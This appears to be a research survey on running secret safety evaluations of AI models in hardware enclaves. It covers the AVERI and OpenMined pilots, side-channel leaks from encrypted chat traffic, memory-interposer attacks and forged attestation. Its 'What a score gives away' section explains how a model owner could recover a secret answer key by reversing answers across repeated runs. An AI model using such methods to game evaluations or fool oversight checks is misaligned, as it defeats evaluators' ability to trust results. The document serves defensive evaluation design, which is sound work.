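| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, public | Reserved AILuminate prompts, secret |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google, with Nvidia's tools for the GPU |
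| Code hidden from the evaluator | None | Some of Google's code |
| Time reported | 28 min 3 s | None |

Neither pilot combined real secrets with an independent cloud. Moving Gemini to Azure would solve AVERI's problem but put Google's weights in a rival's data centre. A cloud company that doesn't develop its own models would suit both sides better. Without one, AVERI could at least check the chip makers' signatures itself. Trask and colleagues plan to return to these weaknesses in future work.

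### The missing figures

The public learned how the test worked, but not how safe the model was. The 2026 report doesn't give scores, the number of prompts or running times. MINT Research says that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures.

The number of prompts would matter even if the result were public. If AVERI sent 100 prompts and found no unsafe answers, the true share of unsafe answers could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 12,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's official test, the upper limit would be about 0.025%. Trask and colleagues also mention version 1.0 of the benchmark in one place and version 1.4 in another, so it is unclear which one AVERI used.

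They say the system runs "with less than 5% compute overhead", but they take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia post on the H100. The 2024 report's figure of under 5% also came from another source. Biderman and colleagues found that the overhead on an H100 depended heavily on the model's size, and Google hasn't published the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The pilot has no overhead measurements of its own, so it isn't evidence that the overhead is small.

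The report's 30 authors all work for organisations that took part, and 15 list Google as an affiliation. Google was also an early funder of OpenMined. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the test and refuses money from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. The authors openly describe their system's weaknesses, which makes their account more credible. But they report no attempt to break into it, so readers can judge it only by its design.

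### What it costs to agree on code

Trask and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power. They don't say how much time the 2026 pilot took, so the 27 minutes from 2024 is the only measurement from either pilot. Although the 2026 test used a single GPU, it involved security, legal and engineering staff at Google, whom OpenMined thanks for their work.

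Some of this work only has to be done once. Lawyers can agree on who pays for the machine, who receives the results and what either side may publish, then use the same terms for later tests. Code review is harder to reuse because the parties approve an exact version of the software. If Google later fixes one bug in its serving code, the hash changes and AVERI has to approve the new version.

Enclaves also require technical work that has little to do with cryptography. In 2024, the organisations had to change their firewall rules so that their servers and the enclave could connect, and both sides had to approve each connection. Security teams generally dislike opening their networks to outsiders. OpenMined says the practical problems it has worked on include avoiding new firewall openings and dealing with partners who update their software at different times or disagree about which shared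 machines they can trust.

Similar complaints came up before either pilot. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of work on OpenMined's earlier platform PyGrid, draws on interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics. Even when the enclave worked as intended, partners struggled with the approval process, were unsure how the system would enforce their rules, and found the low-level security guarantees hard to interpret. The designer prototyped a simplified progress view for people who don't read code, and a page where each party could vote on a proposed computation. The account contains no numbers and comes from someone involved in the product, but participants in the 2024 pilot made much the same complaint, that the process had shown them too much technical detail.

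They suggested something like the padlock in a web browser, which tells people that a connection is encrypted without making them read certificates. This is the long-term goal in the 2026 report. A padlock would save time, but it could hide important facts. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI would have seen a closed padlock even though Google had verified the attestation and part of the code was unchecked. A useful symbol would have to show at least who did the checking.

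Hiding the model's architecture from the evaluator would also help with code review, because the company would have fewer secrets to remove before showing its code. In 2024, Trask and colleagues were working on *deferred execution*, in which a researcher specifies operations on a model without seeing its internals and the enclave carries them out later. The technique was still listed as a next step two years later.

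Demand for outside testing may soon make these delays a bigger problem. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law will require large AI developers to commission independent audits every year from 2028. Those audits concern compliance and needn't involve secret prompts, but if they do, the auditor and the developer will need an arrangement they can reuse instead of negotiating a new one each time.

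### Medical images

Medical researchers have a similar problem, because hospitals can't freely share patients' scans and developers may not want to give away their models. MLCommons runs a platform called MedPerf that sends the model to the hospital, which tests it on its own scans and reports the result. The scans never leave the hospital, which protects patients' privacy, but the hospital receives a copy of the model.

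MedPerf has since evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in Confidential Space, the same Google enclave service that AVERI used. Trask and colleagues mention this work only briefly, citing Kolga and Mattson (2026), who wrote about it in connection with brain-tumour research. If the models belonged to universities or medical companies, Google was only the cloud operator and had little reason to spy on either side, which is much closer to the situation enclaves were designed for.

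Medical images can also be easier to grade. Suppose a model marks the part of a scan that it takes to be a tumour, and a specialist has marked the same scan by hand. A common score for how well the two areas match is

overlap = 2 × (pixels both marked) / (pixels the model marked + pixels the specialist marked)

If the model marks 100 pixels, the specialist marks 120 and they agree on 88, the score is (2 × 88) / (100 + 120), or 0.8. The hospital and the developer can both read this formula in a minute and approve it without revealing anything confidential. AVERI's staff had to judge whether written answers about weapons or self-harm were unsafe, and no formula that short can make that judgement.

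## What can still leak or be forged?

An eavesdropper who can't decrypt a conversation with a language model can still see the size of each message and when it arrives, which is often enough to work out the topic. Someone with access to an enclave's hardware can do much more, including faking the enclave. The model's owner can learn something about the right answers even from a genuine score.

### Message sizes and timing

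Chat services usually *stream* their answers, which means that they send each token as soon as the model has produced it. TLS scrambles the content of these messages but hardly changes their length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

If the constant overhead is 100 bytes, three tokens of 3, 8 and 6 characters arrive as messages of 103, 108 and 106 bytes. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to guess an answer's text from a sequence of such lengths. They accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 53%.

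In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried to recognise a question's topic from encrypted traffic without reconstructing any text. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded the size and arrival time of every encrypted message. They then trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20.

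For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%, where 100% means it ranked every conversation about money laundering above every conversation on other topics. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 models exceeded 98%, but their table shows only 12. Nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, which makes the task much easier than real surveillance. They therefore projected the results if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, the classifier could supposedly still find a fifth of these conversations with 100% precision (no false alarms).

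That projection is shaky. For four of those models, precision drops from 100% to 10.5% if the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. One false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would produce the 10.5% figure, so the 100% results seem to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms on a test set of about that size. The true false-alarm rate could still be one in 800, in which case fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering. Microsoft (2025) also cautions that the precision figures are projections from limited data.

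Someone who watches the institute's own connection has an easier job, because the test will make up a large share of the institute's traffic with the model. The observer could be an internet provider, a foreign intelligence service, or the operator of the cloud where the enclave runs. They would learn what the institute is testing for, but not the 500 questions.

Later work suggests that the traffic reveals more than the topic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models on six kinds of prompt, including adversarial requests. Their classifier used only the sizes and timing of the traffic. It identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the kind of prompt with 76.7%, compared with about 17% for guessing the kind of prompt. They also ran teams of AI agents on ten kinds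 of task and identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy. These conditions favour an attacker, who knows all the possibilities beforehand and has recordings of each. Each kind of prompt also had only ten examples, so the classifier might do worse on an unfamiliar test.

Enclaves can still leak the length of messages. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's enclave service didn't pad its messages, so an observer could infer the length of each request and response. They consider this leak small and generally harmless by itself, though it may help someone guess the text. In an evaluation, it could also reveal the result. A refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer, so an operator could estimate how many of the institute's questions the model refused.

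Anderson and colleagues also found that the timing of requests might reveal which users sent them, even though the service hides users' network addresses behind a relay. Google replied that such links are hard to find among the traffic of its many users. An institute that has an enclave to itself lacks this protection because no other users' traffic is mixed with its own.

### What padding costs

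McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Attacker's score before | Attacker's score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Insert fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

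Grouping worked much better on most of the other models the researchers tested. They told the providers about the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while some other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each streamed message, and Mistral does something similar. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice.

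Microsoft says the remaining risk on its Azure service is no longer practical. This is plausible for ordinary users, because a classifier that scores 92.9% when half of the conversations are on the topic would raise far too many false alarms across a large group of users, where few conversations are on the topic. It is less reassuring for the institute, because an eavesdropper targeting it doesn't have to search through many users' conversations.

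An evaluator doesn't need to see answers appear word by word, so it can turn streaming off, as Microsoft advises worried users to do. The institute can go further by sending all 500 questions in one encrypted file and collecting all the answers in another. If it pads every answer to 8,000 bytes, the second file is only 4 megabytes. An observer then sees only two files of fixed size and the time between them. The institute can also hide most of the timing by having the enclave release the answers at an agreed hour.

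This is much less of a burden than protecting live traffic. *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) lists earlier schemes for hiding which website someone visits, and they add between about 31% and over 100% to the traffic. Researchers later broke one that added up to 60%. The 31% scheme also adds about 34% to the delay, according to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026). A chat company with millions of users would notice that much extra traffic and delay, but an evaluator sending a few megabytes could easily double its traffic.

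Agent tests are harder to protect by holding all messages until the end, because a model that uses tools outside the enclave has to send some messages during the task.

### Attacks on an enclave's memory

An enclave's processor encrypts data before writing it to the memory chips, but the ciphertext still travels along wires on the circuit board. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on those wires: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The attacker puts a small circuit board, an *interposer*, between a memory module and its slot. In TEE.fail, the interposer records the ciphertexts. In Battering RAM, it makes different memory addresses point to the same physical location, which lets the attacker reach data the chip is supposed to keep separate.

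*TEE Anchor* explains that both attacks work because current server chips encrypt memory *deterministically*, which means the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at a certain address, and the chip encrypts them as 7C and E1. An attacker who sees 7C twice knows that the program stored the same word both times. If the attacker learns which word it was, they can read that address from then on without the encryption key.

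In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this to recover an Intel attestation key. When a chip signs a report, it processes its secret key in pieces, and each piece determines which stored values it reads from memory. By recognising the ciphertexts of those values, the researchers could reconstruct the key from a single signature. The machine was fully up to date according to Intel's checks.

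Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They also needed control of the machine's operating system, which an operator already has.

Researchers extracted a signing key from a cryptographic program running inside an enclave on AMD's newest server processors. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertexts from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide them from someone who taps the memory wires.

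Intel and AMD consider attacks like this outside what their products promise to prevent. Neither planned to issue a fix, SC Media reported. Intel has indicated that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so a fix would require new hardware. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because the encryption changed with every write. But they supported at most 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, far too little for even Llama-3-8B, and Intel dropped the protection in its server chips to support up to a terabyte.

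### A fake enclave with a genuine signature

Attackers who read one enclave's memory get the secrets in that enclave. If they steal an attestation key, they can sign a report that passes off an ordinary computer with no memory protection as a genuine enclave running the approved software, without breaking into the institute's enclave.

The fake enclave would pass every check in the five-step exchange that opens an attested channel, because the attacker can use the stolen key to sign a report containing the institute's nonce and the fake enclave's public key. The institute would then encrypt its 500 questions for a machine whose operator can read them all. The attacker could also sign a made-up score, so neither the secrecy of the questions nor the integrity of the result would be protected. The attacker could do the same in every later test until the chip maker discovers the theft and revokes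 the key.

Nvidia's attestation didn't stop Chuang and colleagues from running AI software outside any enclave. They borrowed a valid Nvidia report from a different computer and presented it as their own.

A guarded data centre doesn't solve the problem either, because the attacker can buy a similar server, steal its key in private and divert the institute's connection to a fake enclave. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation report doesn't show where the machine is or who can touch it. It proposes matching the report with a second signature, from a security chip that a cloud company vouches for, so that the institute would know the machine is in that company's data centre. Chuang and colleagues also suggest a stricter remedy, in which users accept only specific processors they know are in a safe place. Several blockchain projects are adopting one or both remedies.

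*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a way to forge reports without opening the machine. It works on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and firmware, but enclaves are supposed to withstand such an attacker.

AMD had tried to limit the damage from insecure firmware by giving each version its own attestation key. The chip starts with a root secret and hashes it repeatedly, and newer firmware gets a value from earlier in the chain. Someone who steals an old version's value can hash it further to get the values for older versions, but can't reverse the hash to get the value for a newer one. Rejecting reports from outdated firmware should therefore keep the institute safe.

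Shen and Qin extracted the root secret, from which an attacker can compute the key for every firmware version. A compromised Milan chip can then appear to run firmware that AMD hasn't released. They reported one flaw to AMD in January 2026 and another in April, and AMD published a security notice about the first. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so the institute's safest response is to accept reports only from newer generations of processors.

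### When the model's owner houses the machine

Enclave makers assume that whoever houses a machine won't attack it physically. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, notes that the same cloud company usually houses the machine and runs the hypervisor, so users are in the odd position of having to trust it not to tamper with the chips while assuming it might tamper with the software.

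A data centre's locks and guards keep strangers away from the server, but they don't protect the test questions from the model's owner if it also owns the building, as Google did in the 2026 pilot. The guards then work for the company that the institute wants to hide its questions from. A technician can open the server without breaking in, and the institute has no way to notice. Proof that the server is in the company's own data centre would only show that the company has physical access to it.

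The equipment costs too little to deter any AI company. As in the pilot, the main deterrent would be the business the company would lose if anyone found out.

If the server were moved to the institute's building, the institute's staff could instead attack its memory and steal the company's weights, which are probably worth far more than the questions. If the parties can't find a neutral data centre, each could send someone to seal the server's case before the test and watch the server during it.

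An attacker could also alter or replace hardware before it arrives at the data centre, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn. Security reviews don't always cover the hardware. Anderson and colleagues spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's service, but their assignment excluded the AMD enclave platform that part of it runs on.

### What a score gives away

Even if the enclave works perfectly, the company that owns the model can learn the right answers by having the model take the test repeatedly. Suppose the institute runs a 100-question true/false test and tells the company the exact score each time. The company's code reads the questions inside the enclave but can't send them out. On the first run, the model scores 72.

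The company then changes its code to reverse the model's answer to question 17, and the score falls to 71, which means the original answer was right. If the score had risen to 73, the original answer would have been wrong. Either way, the company learns the right answer to question 17 without anyone there reading the question.

The company can do the same with the other questions, one run at a time. It needs only 100 runs, because after 99 changes it can work out the last answer from the first score and the other 99 answers. It can then submit a program that scores 100 just by looking up the answers in a stored key.

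The company can recover the key faster by reversing two answers at once. If the score rises by two points, both answers were wrong; if it falls by two, both were right; and if it doesn't change, one was right and one was wrong. Each exact score reveals at most log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits, and the key contains 100 bits, so no strategy can guarantee recovering it in fewer than 16 runs.

The questions can also leak through the score. The company's code could be written to reverse its answer to one question if another question contains a certain word, and the company could then tell from the score whether the word was there. Recovering a whole question this way would take many runs, but confirming a suspicion about its subject might take only two.

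The best defence is to allow few runs. With three runs, the company can try two changes one after the other and learn two answers. The limit has to cover all the company's models together, or the company could enter each change as a new variant. The institute can also withhold the results from the company until testing is finished.

Rounding the score slows the company down but doesn't stop it. If the true score is 72 and the institute rounds to the nearest 5 points, the company sees 70. Reversing one answer takes the true score to 71, which still appears as 70, or to 73, which appears as 75. The company can therefore tell whether its original answer was correct, because 72 is just below the point where the rounded score changes. If it starts further from such a point, it can keep changing answers until the rounded score jumps, and then test the others from there. Rounding loses little useful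 precision, since a score of 72 on 100 questions already has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

The institute could also draw 100 questions at random from its 500 for each run. This sampling would typically shift the score by about 4 points, which would hide a one-point change unless the company could average over many runs.

Delaying scores limits how often the company can learn from them. If it gets one score every three months, 100 runs take 25 years. The institute can also replace questions before it releases a score, so the company learns only about a test no longer in use. But the institute shouldn't wait three months to warn that a model is dangerous. It could announce at once whether the model passed, which reveals at most one bit of information, and publish the exact score later.

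*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave system that keeps this leak small by releasing only one combined result per run.

### Running the test on several makers' enclaves

An institute that doesn't want to rely on one chip maker could run the same test on, for example, Intel, AMD and Amazon enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues point out that readers could then decide which maker's attestation to trust. If the scores agree, an attacker would have had to break all three enclaves to fake the result. But each enclave holds a full copy of the questions and the weights, so an attacker needs to break only one to steal them.

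Suppose each maker's enclave has a 5% chance of being insecure, and that the three chances are independent:

| Makers | Chance that all are insecure and the result can be forged | Chance that at least one is insecure and the secrets leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

The 5% is only an example, and assuming independence is optimistic. TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD because their server chips have the same weakness in memory encryption. An attacker who can break one may therefore be more likely to break the other, which would make forging all the results easier than the table suggests.

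If two of the enclaves report different scores, the institute knows that something is wrong but not which score to believe. A small difference may not be a sign of tampering, because different processors round numbers slightly differently, which may change the model's answers to a few questions.

If secrecy matters more than a checkable score, the institute should use one enclave and choose it carefully. For a less sensitive test, several enclaves may be worth the extra risk to the questions, but the company also has to accept more risk to its weights. As a compromise, the institute could run its secret questions in one enclave and a set of harmless questions in all of them. If the scores on the harmless questions differed widely, the institute would have reason to distrust at least one machine. Similar scores would be weaker evidence, because an operator could run the harmless questions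 properly and cheat on the secret ones.

The institute could also put 250 questions in an Intel enclave and the other 250 in an AMD one. An attacker who broke one enclave would see only half of the questions, but would still see the whole model. The parties could protect both the questions and the model against a single broken enclave by running secure multi-party computation between the two machines, but this would again make the test hundreds of times slower.

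## How can an outsider check a score when the questions stay secret?

Suppose the institute announces that the company's model got 72% of the 500 test questions right. Outsiders can't repeat the test, because the questions are secret. Before relying on the score, a minister would want to know four things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: whether the institute settled on its questions before it saw any answers, whether the questions were any good, whether the score came from running this model on them, and whether customers are using the same model.

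### Fixing the test in advance

The institute could cheat by dropping questions after the test. If it wanted the model to look dangerous, it would drop the ones the model got wrong. It can rule this out by publishing a *commitment* before the test, a value that fixes the questions without revealing them. The simplest commitment is a hash of the file of all the questions and answers. An auditor who later receives the file can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash. Rajore and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box whose contents the recipient can't see without the key and the sender can't change.

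With a single hash, the institute has to reveal either the whole file or nothing. If it hashes each question separately, it can reveal one and keep the rest secret, but short questions are easy to guess. Suppose the test includes many questions of the form "Is this chemical soluble in water?" Once the institute reveals one, everyone knows the wording. Someone with a list of 100,000 chemicals could then hash each question with both possible answers, 200,000 hashes in all, in under a second and see which ones the institute had published.

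A *salt* prevents this. It is a long random number that the institute joins to each question and answer before hashing them:

cᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the salt, qᵢ the question and aᵢ the answer. If the salt has 256 bits, an attacker who guesses the question and answer can't confirm the guess without also guessing the salt. Each question needs its own salt, or revealing one question would give away the salt for all the others. Bricman's hashmarks can't use secret salts, because a model's owner has to be able to check answers without help. They rely instead on slow hashing, which a salted commitment doesn't need.

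The institute can combine its 500 commitments into one value with a *hash tree*. It hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one value, the *root*, is left. For eight questions:

h₁₂ = H(c₁ ‖ c₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), and likewise h₅₆₇₈

root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

To reveal question 3, the institute gives the auditor the question, its answer and its salt, along with c₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor computes c₃, then h₃₄, h₁₂₃₄ and the root. If the result matches the published root, question 3 was in the test from the start, and the other seven questions are still secret. For a test with 500 questions, the auditor needs nine extra hashes, or 288 bytes. The root is short enough to fit in the free field of an enclave's attestation report.

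A root doesn't show when it was computed, so the institute could choose its questions after the test and claim to have computed the root months earlier. To prove that the root existed before the test, the institute can enter it beforehand in a *transparency log*, a public record that people can add to but can't change unnoticed. The log's operator also keeps the entries in a hash tree and regularly signs that tree's latest root. Anyone can use a few hashes from the tree to check that today's log still contains everything in last month's. A dishonest operator could show different logs to different people, but they can detect this by comparing the signed roots they receive.

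The institute could also log ten tests, run them all and announce only the most alarming score. Each entry should name the evaluation it belongs to, so that readers can count the attempts. Even then, a commitment can't show that the institute kept its questions to itself, because it might have given a rival company a copy beforehand.

### Checking that the questions are good

A test can be fixed in advance and still be full of mistakes, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath.

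The institute could let an outside specialist with the right clearance read the whole test. The specialist can hash the questions to confirm that they match the ones the institute committed to. This is the most thorough check, but the public has to trust the specialist's report, and one more person could leak the questions.

Rajore and colleagues point out that an audit can itself be run as a confidential computation. The auditor writes a program that examines the questions inside an enclave or under secure multi-party computation, and sees only the result, which can be as little as a pass or a fail. Such a program can easily find duplicate questions, missing answers, or an answer key in which the right choice is nearly always C, but it is much less likely to detect a wrong answer to a question about growing bacteria.

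The institute can also open a random sample. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong answers. After the institute has published its root, an auditor picks 50 questions at random and the institute reveals them. The chance that the sample contains none of the flawed questions is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (901/951) ≈ 0.072

The auditor therefore has about a 7% chance of approving the test without seeing a single mistake. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of flawed questions and the size of the sample:

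| Flawed questions in 1,000 | Opening 50 misses them all | Opening 100 misses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 50 | 7.2% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.0015% |

Rajore and colleagues use a simpler formula. If a fraction α of the questions are good and the auditor opens κ of them, the chance of seeing only good ones is about α^κ. For α = 0.95 and κ = 100, this gives 0.006, slightly more than in the table because the formula doesn't account for the auditor never opening the same question twice.

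A clean sample is good evidence that the test doesn't have many flawed questions, but it can easily miss a few. If the auditor finds one flawed question among the 50, the best estimate for the whole test is 20 flawed questions, but the true number could be as high as about 90. Random samples are also bad at catching problems that involve more than one question. If two questions are near-copies, the chance that both are among the 50 is about 1 in 400, so a program is better for finding such problems.

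The institute has to commit to its questions before the auditor chooses which ones to inspect. Rajore and colleagues first describe a version without commitments, in which the auditor asks for certain question numbers and the institute sends the questions. This works only if the institute is honest, because a dishonest one could write good questions on the spot. The institute also must not be able to predict which numbers the auditor will pick, or it could put its worst questions under other numbers.

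A dishonest institute could show the auditor a good test and then use a poor one on the model. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues would give the same commitment to the auditor and the company. If the test runs in an enclave, the program inside can recompute the commitment from the questions it receives and stop if the two don't match. Under multi-party computation, the institute would need a zero-knowledge proof to show that the questions match the commitment.

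If the institute publishes the questions it opens for an audit, they may end up in training data, so it has to leave them out of later tests. It could write 1,050 questions, open 50, and score the model on the other 1,000, but every further audit would use up another 50. An auditor who keeps the opened questions secret avoids this loss, but then readers have to trust the auditor's judgement of questions they can't see. For a dangerous subject, keeping them secret is probably the only acceptable choice.

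### Signing the result

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed *Attestable Audits* so that anyone can check which model and which test produced a score. Each of its three protocols runs in a new enclave, which the parties connect to over an attested channel.

1. **Prepare.** The company sends the enclave its full model. The enclave *quantises* it, which means storing the weights with fewer bits so that they need less memory. It hashes both versions, signs the two hashes together and returns the smaller model to the company in encrypted form. The company can skip this step if the full model fits in the enclave used for the audit.
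2. **Audit.** The company sends the model, and the auditor sends the grading code and the questions. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, an isolated area where neither the code nor the model can interfere with the rest of the system. It publishes one combined score and a signed statement containing hashes of the model and the audit material, and then shuts down.
3. **Inference.** When a customer wants to use the model, a new enclave downloads the earlier statements. It hashes the model that the company loads and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. The customer receives each answer with a signed statement that links the model, its audit score, the prompt and the answer.

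The enclaves publish the statements from the first two protocols in a transparency log. The statement from the third goes to the customer, who decides whether to share it. If an audited model gives dangerous advice, the customer can take the signed answer to a regulator as proof. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such statements after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed an audit.

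The audit protocol seems to contain a mistake. Schnabl and colleagues write that the signed statement binds the model and the audit to the score, but in their pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the audit material and publishes the score separately. Someone could then put a different score next to the genuine signature. To fix this, the enclave only has to include the score in what it signs, as it already does in the inference protocol.

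The prepare step proves that the smaller model came from the full one, but no signature can prove that the two behave alike.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the audit on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, running in an Amazon Nitro enclave. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: XSum (summarising news articles), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and ToxicChat (checking for offensive answers). They then repeated the test on two ordinary processors and, with 16-bit weights, on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

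| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Summary similarity (1 is best) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Schnabl and colleagues say in their introduction that their system costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU. That figure matches the ordinary four-core processor ($2.61 / $0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 / $0.12).

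Little of this cost comes from the enclave's protections. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower than the ordinary processor. It cost twice as much because the researchers had to rent an eight-core machine to give the enclave four cores. Most of the rest comes from running a language model without a GPU. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the similar Llama-3-8B on an H100 GPU in confidential mode. This mode reduced throughput by 2.9% when the GPU handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one.

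The institute could afford even the slow version. At these rates, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $29 and take about three days, compared with $0.60 and 41 minutes on the GPU. But a processor this slow can't run a frontier model in a reasonable time, and Schnabl and colleagues note that larger models may not fit in the enclave's memory.

Shrinking the model to make it fit can distort the result. The 4-bit model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model on the GPU. Some of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, and with those excluded, the 4-bit model scored 57.4%. This matters to an institute testing whether a model crosses a danger threshold, because the smaller model may fall below the threshold when the full one wouldn't. The toxicity results don't show a similar effect, since the two rates, 2.4% and 2.6%, differ by only one answer out of 500 (12 versus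 13).

The three processor runs used the same 4-bit model, but their MMLU scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so scores can vary between runs even without tampering. The signature proves that a particular run produced the score but can't show whether another run would match it, so the company has a reason to repeat the test and publish only its best result. If the log also recorded every enclave that started an audit, readers could spot the runs that never led to a published score.

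In this prototype, Amazon both made the enclave and owned the data centre, so readers have to trust it on both counts.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

The inference protocol would let customers check that they are using the audited model, but only if the company runs the model they use in enclaves. An ordinary API gives customers no such proof, so researchers have looked for ways to recognise a model from its answers.

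Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared Llama models sold by nine cloud companies with the weights that Meta had published. They sent the same prompts to both and collected about ten answers to each prompt. To compare two answers, they counted the positions at which both had the same character. They then calculated

distance = (average match within the API's answers) + (average match within the reference answers) − 2 × (average match between the two groups)

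If both groups of answers come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If answers from the same source match in 14 positions on average but answers from different sources match in only 10, the distance is 14 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 8. To check whether chance could explain such a distance, the researchers repeatedly compared the reference model with itself.

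The test typically caught 77% of the changes in trials with models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise the text). In the summer of 2024, they checked 31 commercial endpoints for less than $1 per test and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of its models differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model, did.

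The 11 failures don't prove cheating, because a company that quantises a model to save money, or makes a mistake in its sampling software, gets the same result as one that swaps the model. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that Together saw none of the results before publication.

A seller who expects such a test can defeat it. When Cai and colleagues mixed the answers of a large Llama model with those of a quantised copy, the test could no longer detect the copy once it supplied only 20% of the answers. They also trained classifiers to tell quantised models from the originals by their writing, but these did no better than chance. A seller can also check for well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Such a filter would not recognise the institute's secret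 questions, but the company would then have every question the institute sends through the API.

The problem is worse with unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the makers don't sell them. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers. Of the 24 endpoints they tested at three services, 11 failed a check of the model's identity and another three looked suspicious. Zhang and colleagues stress that a failed check supports the suspicion that the model was swapped but doesn't prove it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, through Google's own API, but about 37% through the resellers. Some safety scores were lower than on the official API and others were nearly twice as high, so a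 safety evaluation run through a reseller could be wrong in either direction.

Recent tests are cheaper and work on current models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour at random. Models don't choose evenly, and the answers they pick most often differ from model to model. The researchers ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the counts with those from a trusted source, using a standard statistical test. They tried this on 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, by substituting each one for every other. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

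If a seller swaps the model for only some requests, an outsider can use the same counts to estimate what share were swapped. In simulations where half the requests were swapped, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and by under 2 points with 500. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes another method for partial swaps, which first adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as a changed sampling setting, and then counts the individual answers that would still be unusual for the claimed model.

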